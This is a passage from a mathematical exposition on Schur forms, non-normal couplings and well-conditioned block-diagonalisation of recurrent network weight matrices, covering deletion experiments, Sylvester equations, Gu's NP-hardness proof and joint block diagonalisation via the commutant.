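where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The quantity $\|N\|_F$ is the basis of Henrici's departure from normality, as *What Is a (Non)normal Matrix?* (2020) explains. It is 1.00 for the two memories and also for the slow oscillator. For the four-neuron network, the squared weights and the squared eigenvalues both add up to 1.96, so $\|N\|_F$ is 0, and the block-diagonal form found by hand was already its Schur form.

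### The order of the eigenvalues

The eigenvalues can appear on the diagonal of $T$ in any order, and each order needs its own $Q$. For the two-neuron network, putting 0.8 first gives

$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.01}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ -0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the original order, the pattern with eigenvalue 0.8 drives the pattern with eigenvalue 0.9, while in the new order the 0.9 pattern drives the 0.8 pattern. Both descriptions are exact. In both, the source lies on or close to neuron 2 and the receiver on or close to neuron 1, so activity flows the same way, but the eigenvalues of the source and receiver are swapped. Neither description therefore shows that the slow memory controls the fast one, or the reverse.

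With three or more eigenvalues, the strengths change too. László (2004), in *Perturbed Schur Decomposition Applied for Normal Hessenberg Matrices*, quotes a textbook example of two matrices that differ only by an orthogonal change of basis:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 3\sqrt2 \\ 0 & 1 & \sqrt2 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

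The pattern with eigenvalue 3 drives the pattern with eigenvalue 1 at strength 4 in the left matrix and about 1.4 in the right one. The squared couplings add up to 21 in both matrices, as the formula for $\|N\|_F^2$ requires, so reordering only redistributes this total among the couplings.

A coupling therefore has a meaning only relative to an order, and there are far too many orders to try. The 54 blocks of a typical random matrix for 100 neurons can be arranged in about $2 \times 10^{71}$ ways. If we divide the eigenvalues into a leading set and a remaining set, the total strength of the couplings from the remaining patterns into the subspace that the leading patterns span is less arbitrary. Reordering the eigenvalues within either set changes neither this total nor the subspace. It does change the couplings inside each set.

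### Feedforward chains in recurrent circuits

Neuroscientists used the Schur form to explain how a circuit full of feedback loops can behave as if it had none. Let one unit stand for a population of excitatory neurons and another for a population of inhibitory ones, with the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each unit influences itself and the other. But if we take the sum $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the difference $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ as patterns, the Schur form is

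$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference drives the sum but gets no feedback from it. After a pulse of 1 in the excitatory unit, the network's state goes from $(1,0)$ to $(2,2)$ to $(0,0)$. A small imbalance between excitation and inhibition thus produces a large response in both units, which ends one step later.

Murphy and Miller argued in 2009 that this mechanism, balanced amplification, should be important wherever strong inhibition balances strong excitation. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) applied a similar idea to short-term memory, which earlier work had explained with positive feedback. Even in a recurrent network, activity can outlast a stimulus by moving through a chain of network states, and suitable tuning turns such a chain into a perfect integrator of its inputs.

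Hennequin, Vogels and Gerstner (2012), in *Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks*, calculated how much of this would occur by chance in large linear networks driven by noise. Half the neurons were excitatory and half inhibitory, and any neuron connected to any other with probability $p$. Their model runs in continuous time, and they put the couplings below the diagonal, so influence runs from the first pattern to the last. They used the Schur basis because its patterns are perpendicular, so their variances add up to the total variance of the neurons. The diagonal of the Schur form determines how quickly each pattern fades, and the couplings below it produce amplification that does not depend on slow decay.

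The triangle of one-way couplings is large but amplifies activity only weakly. The eigenvalues of these networks fill a disc of radius $R$, and nearly all the couplings have variance $R^2/N$ in a network of $N$ neurons. Couplings into the uniform pattern, in which all neurons are equally active, have a larger variance, $R^2p/(1-p)$, which does not shrink as the network grows. If no pattern may last more than twice as long as activity in an isolated neuron, the couplings raise the average variance of the activity by at most 10%. Hennequin and colleagues concluded that strong and fast amplification needs structured wiring. In their example, all connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons were reciprocal, and all connections within each type ran one way. This kept the eigenvalues away from instability, which allowed stronger weights.

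Even these statistics depend on the choice of basis. When Hennequin and colleagues used an arbitrary Schur basis, couplings tended to be stronger when the receiving pattern came later in the list. The couplings had the same variance, $R^2/N$, only after they fixed the uniform pattern as the last one.

Their formulas also imply that the couplings in a random network hold a share $(1+p)/2$ of the total squared weight, or 55% when one in ten possible connections exists. *Extracting functionally feedforward networks from a population of spiking neurons* uses the same share to analyse connectivity estimated from neural activity, and interprets it as the proportion of ongoing dynamics that feedforward connections drive. By this measure, a random network is already more than half feedforward, so we need to compare a high share in a brain recording or a trained network with the share in random matrices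 of the same kind before inferring anything about learning.

### Training the Schur factors

The nnRNN of Kerg and colleagues reverses the procedure. It has no dense recurrent matrix to decompose, because training adjusts the factors themselves:

$$W = P\,(\Lambda + T)\,P^{T}.$$

Here $T$ holds only the couplings, again below the diagonal, and $\Lambda$ consists of rotation blocks, each with its own angle and scale. One optimiser keeps $P$ orthogonal, a penalty keeps the scales near 1, and the couplings can take any value, with a mild penalty on their size. Kerg and colleagues never compute a Schur decomposition during training, which would be slow and can be inaccurate when the eigenvalues are very sensitive to small errors.

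Since the couplings are parameters, one can read them off after training. On a copy task, which required the network to repeat ten symbols after a 200-step delay, practically no couplings remained, and the rotation angles were spread evenly. When the task was to predict the next character of English text, the triangle filled with couplings, some of which formed a chain in which each pattern fed the next, and the angles lined up with one another. A network that recognised digits from scrambled pixels fell between these two cases.

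The nnRNN's advantage on text over networks with orthogonal recurrent matrices was small. With about 1.32 million parameters each, the nnRNN scored 1.47 bits per character and the best orthogonal network scored 1.49 (lower is better). With training sequences twice as long, the scores were 1.49 and 1.52. An LSTM scored 1.37. Fixing every scale at 1 gave 1.46 on the shorter sequences, but one of five training runs failed, and two of five failed on the longer sequences.

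Training can settle on any order of the blocks, so the chain in the text network describes only one of many possible orders. Another order would show different couplings. The copy task result doesn't depend on the order, because a matrix with pure rotation blocks and no couplings in one order is normal, and so has no couplings in any order.

### Deleting couplings from trained tanh networks

The couplings of an ordinary trained network are harder to interpret because nothing in its design separates them from the rest of the matrix. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, tested such couplings by deleting them from networks with one layer of tanh neurons and no biases. Rotating a tanh network generally changes what it computes, so Dräger used the Schur basis only to edit $W$ and ran every edited network in its original neuron basis.

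The procedure starts by ordering the diagonal blocks by the absolute size of their eigenvalues, largest first. Eigenvalues of at least 0.9 times the largest form a leading group, $R$, and the others form its complement, $C$. This sorts the couplings into three sets:

- $T_{RR}$, between patterns of the leading group;
- $T_{C\to R}$, from the complement into the leading group;
- $T_{CC}$, between patterns of the complement.

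Dräger sets one or more of these couplings to zero, rebuilds the recurrent matrix as $Q\tilde{T}Q^{T}$ and runs the network again without retraining the input or readout weights. Retraining the readout would instead test whether the information is still somewhere in the hidden state. The deletions don't change the diagonal blocks, so the rebuilt matrix has the same eigenvalues as $W$, and any loss of performance must have another cause.

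In Dräger's copy task, the network receives eight symbols, each a list of eight numbers that are 1 or −1. The input then stops, and the network has to keep reproducing the sequence. Accuracy is the share of correct signs over the next 128 symbols, and guessing would give 0.5. Dräger trained networks with 56, 64 and 72 neurons and reports deletions for two 72-neuron networks that had solved the task. One of them started from a random orthogonal matrix and trained without constraints:

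| Couplings deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 1.00 |
| $T_{CC}$ | 1.00 |
| $T_{RR}$ | 0.876 |
| $T_{RR}$ and $T_{CC}$ | 0.875 |
| $T_{C\to R}$ | 0.639 |
| $T_{C\to R}$ and $T_{CC}$ | 0.639 |
| $T_{RR}$ and $T_{C\to R}$ | 0.624 |
| all three | 0.624 |

Deleting $T_{CC}$ makes practically no difference, whatever else is missing. Deleting $T_{C\to R}$ brings the network most of the way down to guessing. (A separate table in the paper has 0.634 for this deletion.)

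The harmless deletion removed few couplings. The leading group has 64 dimensions, as many as there are numbers to store, and the complement has eight, so $T_{CC}$ contains at most 28 of the roughly 2,550 possible couplings, compared with 512 for $T_{C\to R}$. Dräger repeated the test with thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95 and got the same results, but the leading group had 64 dimensions each time, so the deletions were the same. The check does establish that there is a clear gap between the eigenvalues of the two groups.

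The other 72-neuron network kept an accuracy of 1.00 under every deletion tested. This was expected, because its recurrent matrix is built as an orthogonal matrix times rotation blocks times the transpose of the orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix is normal, so there was almost nothing to delete.

Dräger then trained 64-neuron networks, three for each task, on three tasks from neuroscience. In the flip-flop task, a network has to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels. In sine generation, it produces a wave with the frequency given by a cue. In context-dependent integration, it has to accumulate the input that a context signal marks as relevant. Dräger measures error as the fraction of the target's variance that the output fails to explain, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than a constant output at the target's mean. The table shows how much each deletion added to the error,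 with the standard error over the three networks:

| Task | Error before deletion | Added by deleting $T_{C\to R}$ | Added by deleting $T_{CC}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 0.0048 | 0.0945 ± 0.0094 | 0.0496 ± 0.0054 |
| Sine generation | 0.0036 | 1.73 ± 0.34 | 2.08 ± 0.23 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.0104 | 0.37 ± 0.16 | 0.94 ± 0.03 |

Deleting $T_{RR}$ had almost no effect on the flip-flop task and little on sine generation. Deleting $T_{CC}$, which the copy network could do without, did the most damage in two of the three tasks. After losing either $T_{C\to R}$ or $T_{CC}$, the flip-flop networks still explain about 90% of the variance, but the sine networks do much worse than a constant output. For the sine networks, Dräger divides the added error by the relative size of the deleted couplings and gets 21.1 ± 5.1 for $T_{C\to R}$ and 12.3 ± 1.5 for $T_{CC}$. These ratios imply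 that the deletions changed $T$ by only about 8% and 17% of its norm, respectively.

Dräger suggests that, in the integration task, couplings within the complement support a slow accumulated variable. This would be possible in a linear network even though each complement pattern fades faster than the leading ones, because a chain of coupled patterns can hold a signal longer than any single pattern in it, as a delay line does. The deletions don't test for such a chain.

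Dräger is cautious about all of these results because they come from a small number of single-layer networks without gates, with similar widths and simple tasks. Simple tasks may occupy only a few dimensions of the hidden state, so a deletion could be harmless because it misses those dimensions, even if the same couplings would matter elsewhere. Testing this alternative explanation would require measuring how much the deleted couplings overlap with the directions of greatest activity and with those that the readout uses. Deleting random couplings of equal total strength for comparison would also help.

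The ordering can also be unstable. All the eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix have absolute value 1, so in networks initialized with one, many eigenvalues may still have nearly equal absolute values after training. A slight change in the weights could then reorder the leading patterns and change what counts as $T_{RR}$. $T_{C\to R}$ is less sensitive to this because it depends only on which eigenvalues belong to each group.

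### Ordered influence and independence

The leading group and the complement have no eigenvalue in common, so the matrix already splits into two exact modules, one for each group, in a basis that need not be orthogonal. The complement's module is tilted towards the leading patterns. Deleting $T_{C\to R}$ replaces it with a module orthogonal to those patterns. This changes the network itself, so it does not test whether the two groups are separate modules.

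The same thing happens in the two-neuron network. Deleting its only coupling leaves two memories with the same eigenvalues as before, but a pulse at neuron 2 no longer reaches neuron 1, where it used to produce a peak of 2.69. A readout from neuron 1 would lose the signal completely. The loss would show that the task relied on activity passing from neuron 2 to neuron 1, but it would be wrong to infer that the original matrix had no independent parts.

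The strength of a coupling isn't enough to answer the question either. If both eigenvalues of this network were 0.85, its coupling would still be 1, but the network would be a single Jordan block.

Every real matrix, including a random one, has a Schur form for every order of its eigenvalues, so finding that influence runs in only one direction between a network's Schur patterns is not a discovery about that network. A large block of zeros in the triangle would be informative. If all the couplings between two groups of patterns are zero, and no third group links them, the groups are independent in both directions and orthogonal to each other, so small errors in the weights do little harm to the split. Random matrices have about half their squared weight in the triangle and practically never contain such a block. If the couplings between two groups are not zero, the Schur form gives an order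 of influence but does not determine whether a non-orthogonal change of basis could remove the couplings without magnifying errors too much.

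## Searching for well-conditioned blocks

Given two groups of eigenvalues, one linear equation and a short formula determine whether a change of basis can remove the couplings between the groups, and what the condition number of that change of basis would be. Choosing the groups is much harder. The number of modules a program finds depends on the condition number its user will accept.

### Removing a coupling

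Suppose an orthogonal change of basis has brought $W$ to the Schur form

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} A_1 & F \\ 0 & A_2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with one group of eigenvalues in $A_1$, the others in $A_2$, and the coupling in $F$. Leave the axes of the first group where they are and tilt those of the second by an unknown matrix $P$:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} I & P \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1}TG = \begin{pmatrix} A_1 & A_1P - PA_2 + F \\ 0 & A_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

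The diagonal blocks stay the same, and the coupling vanishes exactly when

$$A_1P - PA_2 = -F .$$

This is a Sylvester equation. It is linear in the entries of $P$ and has exactly one solution whenever $A_1$ and $A_2$ share no eigenvalue. The first module then lies along the original axes of the first group, and the columns of $P$ stacked on the identity span the second module. Mathematicians call such a pair reducing subspaces, the term used in *A brief overview of spectral perturbation Theory* (Alam, 2025).

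If both blocks are single numbers, the solution is $P = -F/(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)$, so a strong coupling or a small gap between the eigenvalues makes $P$ large. For the two-neuron network whose weight matrix has rows $(0.9, 1)$ and $(0, 0.8)$, $P = -1/0.1 = -10$.

In larger blocks, one large entry of $P$ can produce others. Take three neurons with the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

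and try to separate the eigenvalue 0.9 from the other two. The first entry of $P$ is again −10. The second has to satisfy $0.7\,p_2 = -1 + p_1 = -11$, which gives $p_2 = -15.7$, although 0.9 and 0.2 are far apart.

### The separation of two blocks

The size of $P$ depends partly on $F$ and partly on the two blocks. The blocks' share is their separation,

$$\text{sep}(A_1, A_2) = \min_{X \neq 0} \frac{\|A_1X - XA_2\|_F}{\|X\|_F},$$

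with the norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ of the previous section. Setting $X = P$ gives $\|P\|_F \le \|F\|_F / \text{sep}(A_1, A_2)$, a bound that also appears as a lemma in *A Subspace Shift Technique for Nonsymmetric Algebraic Riccati Equations* (2010). The separation is zero exactly when the blocks have a common eigenvalue. For normal blocks it equals the smallest gap between an eigenvalue of one and an eigenvalue of the other.

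For non-normal blocks it can be far smaller than the gap. Two other rules in the same lemma combine to give

$$\text{sep}(A_1, A_2) \ge \frac{\text{gap}}{\kappa_V(A_1)\,\kappa_V(A_2)},$$

so nearly parallel eigenvectors inside either block can use up the advantage of well-separated eigenvalues. Varah (1977), in *On the Separation of Two Matrices*, worked out how bad this gets. In one of his examples, a block of size four has ones on its diagonal and −1 just above it, and a second block of size four has 0.5 on its diagonal and ones just above it. The gap is 0.5, but the separation is 0.00034, so some coupling of size 1 between these blocks requires a $P$ of size 2,900.

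Varah then filled upper-triangular matrices of size 12 with random numbers between 0 and 1 and split one into two diagonal blocks at every possible point. The separations ranged from about $10^{-4}$ down to $2 \times 10^{-8}$, and were similar when he spaced the eigenvalues evenly. He concluded that the invariant subspaces of non-normal matrices are "incredibly ill-conditioned in general", which is too pessimistic for dense random matrices. The couplings in his triangular matrices are as large as the eigenvalues and all have the same sign, whereas those in the Schur form of a large random network are smaller than the spread of the eigenvalues by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$. Chalker and Mehlig found that the typical overlaps for dense matrices grow only in proportion to $N$.

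Calculating the separation exactly takes a lot of computation. Netlib's *Computing s and sep*, a page from the manual of the linear algebra library LAPACK, gives it as the smallest singular value of a matrix with $m(n-m)$ rows, where $m$ is the size of the first block. Splitting 100 neurons in half gives 2,500 rows, which is manageable, but splitting 1,000 in half gives 250,000. LAPACK instead estimates the separation by solving a few Sylvester equations, each requiring a number of operations that grows at most as $n^3$.

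A related quantity, sep-lambda, is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which changing each of two blocks by at most $\varepsilon$ can give them a common eigenvalue, and also the value at which their pseudospectra first touch. The first algorithm for computing it, from 2006, needed work growing as $n^7$ for two blocks of size $n$. Mitchell (2019), in *Fast Computation of Sep$_\lambda$ via Interpolation-based Globality Certificates*, reduced this to roughly $n^3$ in most cases, multiplied by the number of points at which the method evaluates a test function.

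Sep-lambda is a poor measure of how fragile a module is because it ignores the coupling. For the blocks 0.9 and 0.8 it is 0.05, yet a lower-left weight of −0.0025 merges the two memories, as an earlier section showed. For two neurons the merging weight is $-\text{sep}^2/(4F)$, so a stronger coupling $F$ makes the split more fragile even when the eigenvalues don't change.

### The best condition number for a chosen split

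The matrix $G$ is only one of many that separate the two groups, since any basis will do inside each module. James Demmel found the best choice in 1983. The numerical analyst Ming Gu (1994), in *Finding Well-Conditioned Similarities to Block-diagonalize Nonsymmetric Matrices is NP-hard*, restates the result: the smallest possible condition number is

$$\kappa_{\text{best}} = \|P\| + \sqrt{1 + \|P\|^2},$$

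where $\|P\|$ is again the largest stretch factor. Perpendicular unit vectors inside each module achieve it.

If $\theta$ is the smallest angle between a direction in one module and a direction in the other, then $\|P\| = \cot\theta$ and the formula becomes $\kappa_{\text{best}} = \cot(\theta/2)$. In the two-neuron network, $\|P\| = 10$ gives $\kappa_{\text{best}} = 10 + \sqrt{101} \approx 20$, which agrees with the 5.7 degrees between its eigenvectors. The square root in the formula is the norm of the projector onto either module, about 10 in this network.

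The formula gives the correct angle only if $P$ comes from an orthogonal Schur basis. In the eigenvector basis, for instance, the two-neuron matrix is already diagonal, so $P = 0$ and the formula would return a perfect 1. The condition number of 20 would then come from the change of basis from neurons to eigenvectors, which the formula doesn't measure.

A limit $\tau$ on the condition number means that $\|P\| \le (\tau - 1/\tau)/2$. With a limit of 10, $\|P\|$ can be at most 4.95, which is too small to split the two memories, while a limit of 100 raises the maximum to almost 50, which is enough. With the coupling fixed at 1, the eigenvalues would have to be at least 0.2 apart to meet the limit of 10 and 0.02 apart to meet the limit of 100.

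### Split, merge and try again

Bavely and Stewart turned these ideas into a practical algorithm in 1979. SLICOT, a library of routines for control engineering, contains several versions of it, and the documentation of SLICOT's *MB03RZ* describes the steps:

1. Put the matrix into Schur form, and take the first diagonal block as $A_1$ and everything after it as $A_2$.
2. Solve the Sylvester equation for $P$, stopping if any entry exceeds a preset limit.
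3. If every entry stays within the limit, accept $A_1$ as a finished block and start again on $A_2$.
4. Otherwise, find the eigenvalue in $A_2$ closest to the mean of those in $A_1$, move it next to $A_1$ by an orthogonal change of basis, add it to $A_1$ and return to step 2.

For real matrices, a complex pair moves as a unit. The work usually grows as $n^3$, but it can grow as $n^4$ if most attempts fail.

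For the three-neuron matrix with a limit of 5, the attempt to split off 0.9 fails because $P$ has the entries −10 and −15.7. The algorithm then adds the nearest eigenvalue, 0.8, to the block and tries to separate this pair from 0.2. Now $P$ has the entries 0.95 and −1.67, so the split succeeds and gives two modules. With a limit of 20, the first attempt succeeds, 0.8 and 0.2 then separate easily, and the matrix has three modules.

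MATLAB's bdschur function block-diagonalises a matrix while keeping the condition number of the change of basis below a limit, CONDMAX, set by the user. According to MathWorks' *bdschur*, the function behaves like the ordinary eigenvalue routine with that constraint added. It keeps a Jordan block or a tight cluster of eigenvalues together and separates it from the rest. If the matrix is safely diagonalisable, the two routines give equivalent results.

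The order in which the algorithm tries the eigenvalues can matter as much as the limit. Sima (2025) tested this on matrix pencils in *Performance improvement in computing the block diagonal form of matrix pencils*. A matrix pencil is a pair of matrices that describes a slightly more general linear system, and a recurrent matrix is the case in which the second matrix is the identity. For a random pencil of size 100 and a limit of 100 on the entries, the standard algorithm returned a single block of size 100. With a limit of 5,000, every block had size one or two, the smallest possible.

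Sima then grouped the eigenvalues into six clusters by the distances between them and reordered them before starting, so that the solver would process the most isolated ones first. This gave the complete split even with the limit of 100. The limit applies to the entries of each step's transform, not to the final basis, so the two runs at 100 didn't necessarily restrict the final condition number equally. Still, someone who ran only the standard version would have reported one module instead of at least fifty.

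On a pencil of size 999, clustering mainly saved time. The standard algorithm took 63 seconds and found 135 blocks, the largest of size 734. With clustering first, it took 4.7 seconds and found 141 blocks, the largest of size 719. Both runs left more than 70% of the state in one block because so many eigenvalues were badly separated.

### How many modules there are

A module count is therefore hard to interpret without the tolerance used to obtain it. In the three-neuron matrix, the split with the lowest condition number, 4.1, separates the eigenvalue 0.2 from the other two. Splitting off 0.9 alone gives a condition number of 37, and splitting off 0.8 alone gives 39. A researcher who accepts condition numbers up to 4 finds one module. A limit of 10 or 30 gives two modules, and a limit of 50 gives three.

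Software defaults differ enough to change the number of blocks found. The MATLAB source file by Gahinet (2002) sets CONDMAX to about 67 million, which is one over the square root of the rounding unit in double precision. The *bdschur* function in Nelson, a free language similar to MATLAB, uses 10,000. Sima gives 5,000 as a typical limit on the entries and 100 as a low one. A split with a condition number of a million would pass the MATLAB default but not Nelson's.

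Even a limit on entries does not determine the condition number. In the two-neuron network, the plain transform $G$ with $P = -10$ has a condition number of 102. Rescaling its second column to length one reduces this to 20 without changing either module. Sima's program rescales in this way because the condition number otherwise grows as the square of $\|P\|$. According to the documentation for SLICOT's *MB03RD.f*, an older routine for real matrices, the condition number of each transform is roughly the square of the limit, and the product of several acceptable transforms may not be well-conditioned. The documentation for the newer complex routine gives the condition number of each transform as roughly the limit itself. It is safest to compute the condition number of the final basis directly.

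The defaults suit matrices known to about 16 digits, but trained weights are less certain. If the weights are off by a matrix $E$, the rewritten weights may be off by up to $\kappa(G)\,\|E\|$, so a zero between two blocks is accurate only to within that amount. For instance, changing the lower-left weight of the two-neuron network by −0.0025 brings back couplings of about 0.025 in both directions between its two modules. At the MATLAB default, single-precision rounding alone could make this uncertainty larger than the weights.

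The tolerance should therefore match the error in the weights, like the $\varepsilon$ of the pseudospectrum. It helps to plot the number and sizes of the blocks over a range of tolerances. The two-module description of the three-neuron matrix holds for tolerances from 4.1 to almost 40, which makes it more trustworthy than a split that appears only at 39. A report should also give the norm of $P$ for each split and the order in which the program tried the eigenvalues.

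A report should also state the units of the hidden state, because they affect the condition number. Measuring neuron 1 of the two-neuron network in units ten times as large changes its coupling to 0.1 and $P$ to −1, and reduces the condition number of the split from 20 to 2.4. In a tanh network, all neurons share the range from −1 to 1, which gives a natural scale. The choice of units is more arbitrary in a linear network, and whitening the hidden state, as MIPS does, can change the module count.

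Random matrices provide the baseline. In a complex Gaussian matrix with 100 neurons, modes with eigenvalues halfway between the centre of the disc and its edge have a median overlap of 45, which corresponds to a condition number of about 13 for separating one mode from all the others. About one in five of these modes could be split off with a condition-number limit of 10, and all but about one in 2,000 with a limit of 100. Splitting a single mode off a trained network is therefore unremarkable at a limit of 100, but not at 2 or 3.

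### Why no fast search is always right

The Sylvester equation and Demmel's formula quickly give the best condition number for any given grouping. But $k$ real eigenvalues can be split into two groups in $2^{k-1} - 1$ ways, and the split-and-merge algorithm tries only a few of them. Gu's proof implies that there is probably no efficient way to do better in every case.

Gu's theorem concerns a yes-or-no problem he calls Dichotomy. Given an upper-triangular matrix with distinct diagonal entries and a tolerance $\tau$, the problem is to decide whether some change of basis with condition number at most $\tau$ splits the matrix into two blocks. He showed that Dichotomy is NP-complete, which means that a proposed split is easy to check, but an algorithm that always decided the problem efficiently could be used to efficiently solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Allowing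 more than two blocks doesn't help, since merging blocks in the same basis turns any finer split into a split in two.

The proof turns subset sum, a problem already known to be NP-complete, into a question about eigenvectors. Subset sum asks whether some of the positive integers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ add up to exactly $b$, where $b$ is larger than each of them. Gu sets $\delta = 1/b^2$ and builds a matrix with $m+3$ eigenvectors. The first is $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The next $m+1$ also begin with 1, and each has one other nonzero entry, $2\delta$, in a position of its own. These $m+2$ eigenvectors are thus almost parallel. The last eigenvector is a weighted sum of them, plus a tiny component $\delta^2$ in a new direction. The weights are

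$$g_1, \quad -1, \quad \frac{a_1}{b}, \quad \dots, \quad \frac{a_m}{b},$$

where $g_1$ is so negative that the others can never cancel it.

Any split puts the last eigenvector into one of the two groups. Let $S$ be the other group. The last eigenvector leans towards $S$ by the weighted sum of the eigenvectors in $S$, and because these all point in almost the same direction, the lean is close to the plain sum of their weights. Gu's bounds on the best condition number for this split are

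$$\frac{2\,\left|\sum_{i \in S} g_i\right|}{\delta^2} \;\le\; \kappa_{\text{best}} \;\le\; \frac{8(m+3)}{\delta} + \frac{2\,\left|\sum_{i \in S} g_i\right|}{\delta^2}.$$

The weights in $S$ cancel only if $S$ contains the −1 and fractions $a_i/b$ that add up to 1, so the corresponding integers add up to $b$. The condition number is then at most $8(m+3)b^2$. If no such subset exists, the sum of the weights is a nonzero integer multiple of $1/b$, so its absolute value is at least $1/b$, and the condition number is at least $2b^3$ for every split. Gu sets the tolerance between these two bounds, at $b^{2.5}$ rounded down. This works when $b$ exceeds $64(m+3)^2$, and a direct method solves subset sum efficiently for smaller $b$. An algorithm for Dichotomy would therefore solve subset sum.

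Finding a split whose condition number is within a polynomial factor of the best is also NP-hard. The gap between $b^2$ and $b^3$ separates the two cases, and $b$ can be larger than any fixed polynomial in $m$, so an algorithm that found such a split could tell the cases apart.

### Hard matrices and trained ones

The matrices in Gu's proof are very different from the ones a researcher would hope to split. With three integers and $b = 10{,}000$, some eigenvalues are only $10^{-8}$ apart and the tolerance is $10^{10}$. Any sensible limit would rule out every split of such a matrix, whether or not the subset exists.

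Brimkov, Codenotti and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strong NP-completeness of a Matrix Similarity Problem* that Dichotomy is NP-complete in the strong sense, so it stays hard when the integers in the input are small. They call the difficulty purely combinatorial and suggest that it may arise even for well-scaled matrices with small entries.

Both theorems concern the worst case, so they would hold even if hard matrices were extremely rare among trained networks. Gu notes that some algorithm may still solve most practical cases efficiently. For small networks, exhaustive search works. A matrix with 20 separate pieces can be split in two in 524,287 ways, and a computer can apply Demmel's formula to each one. A typical random 100-neuron matrix has 54 pieces, which gives too many splits to check.

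The difficulty also disappears if one may perturb the matrix first, as in the results on Davies' conjecture. *Pseudospectral Shattering, the Sign Function, and Diagonalization in Nearly Matrix Multiplication Time* (2022) turns that idea into a fast randomised algorithm. For a matrix of norm at most 1 and a perturbation of size $\delta$, the condition number is at most of order $n^{2.5}/\delta$. This is consistent with Gu's result because his problem fixes both the matrix and the tolerance.

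When a program finds a split in a trained network's weight matrix, the split's condition number is easy to check, and the split is valid however the program found it. But because the search is hard, a program that returns one large block may have missed a good split among the groupings it never tried, as happened with Sima's pencil of size 100. Running the search again with other orders and clusterings may find one, but only a search that covers every grouping can prove that none exists.

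## Blocks shared by several matrices

Almost any single recurrent matrix splits into blocks in some basis, so finding its modules is weak evidence about what a network has learned. But many networks have several matrices, and finding a single basis that splits them all is much stronger evidence.

In some networks the input selects the matrix, as in the bracket-counting network of Foerster and colleagues, where each symbol has its own. In a nonlinear network, local behaviour also depends on the state. The Jacobian is the matrix of the best linear approximation to the network's update at a given state. For a tanh network it is

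$$J_t = D_t W ,$$

where $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of tanh at each neuron, $1 - h_t^2$. The weights in $W$ stay fixed, but the Jacobian changes from step to step.

If one basis makes all the matrices block-diagonal, with the blocks in the same places, then every product of the matrices is block-diagonal too, and the modules stay separate whatever order the matrices are applied in. If each matrix is block-diagonal only in its own basis, activity that starts in one module can spread to others at the next step.

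A random pair of matrices almost never has a joint split, because the split would have to satisfy twice as many equations as there are unknowns. Dividing an $n$-dimensional state into parts of dimension $k$ and $n-k$ leaves $2k(n-k)$ numbers to choose, and each matrix imposes $2k(n-k)$ equations, one for each entry that has to be zero. With a single matrix, the number of equations equals the number of unknowns, which is why a split usually exists. *Perturbation Analysis for Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization* (2017) makes a similar argument for a related problem.

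### The commutant

Let $A_1, \dots, A_N$ be the network's matrices. Their commutant is the set of all matrices $X$ that commute with every one of them:

$$A_i X = X A_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N .$$

The commutant always contains the multiples of the identity. In *Algorithms for Simultaneous Block Triangularization and Block Diagonalization of Sets of Matrices*, Al-Dweik, Ghanam and colleagues (2022) prove that the matrices can be block diagonalized together exactly when the commutant also contains a matrix with at least two distinct eigenvalues.

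One direction is easy to prove. If a joint split exists, let $X$ leave every state in the first block unchanged and double every state in the second. Each $A_i$ maps each block into itself, so $X$ commutes with every $A_i$.

For the other direction, take an $X$ from the commutant with distinct eigenvalues. The generalised eigenspace of an eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the set of vectors $v$ for which $(X - \lambda I)^m v = 0$ for some $m$. It contains the eigenvectors and the rest of their Jordan chains, and the generalised eigenspaces of all the eigenvalues together fill the state space. Since $A_i$ commutes with $X$,

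$$(X - \lambda I)^m A_i v = A_i (X - \lambda I)^m v = 0 ,$$

so $A_i$ maps each generalised eigenspace into itself. These spaces are the blocks.

In real coordinates, each conjugate pair of complex eigenvalues has to stay in the same block, so $X$ needs more than a single conjugate pair of eigenvalues to give a split. For example, every rotation of the plane commutes with a quarter turn, whose eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$, but no real basis splits the plane for all the rotations.

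Finding the commutant only requires solving linear equations. Stack the columns of $X$ into one long vector, $\text{vec}(X)$. The condition for each matrix becomes

$$(I \otimes A_i - A_i^{T} \otimes I)\,\text{vec}(X) = 0 ,$$

where $\otimes$, the Kronecker product, replaces each entry of the left matrix by that entry times the right matrix. The algorithm of Al-Dweik and colleagues stacks these equations for all $i$, solves them, picks a solution with at least two distinct eigenvalues and uses bases of its generalised eigenspaces as the columns of a matrix $S$. Every $S^{-1}A_iS$ is then block-diagonal. A solution with as many distinct eigenvalues as possible gives the finest split, and a random combination of solutions almost always has that many. If two blocks are copies of each other, however, a random real combination may give them a complex pair of eigenvalues and so merge them, which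 makes it worth trying several.

For a single matrix $W$ with distinct eigenvalues, $W$ itself can serve as $X$, and the method returns the ordinary eigenvalue split.

### A pair with no orthogonal split

Al-Dweik and colleagues illustrate the method with the pair

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\2&2&0\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\2&1&0\\0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

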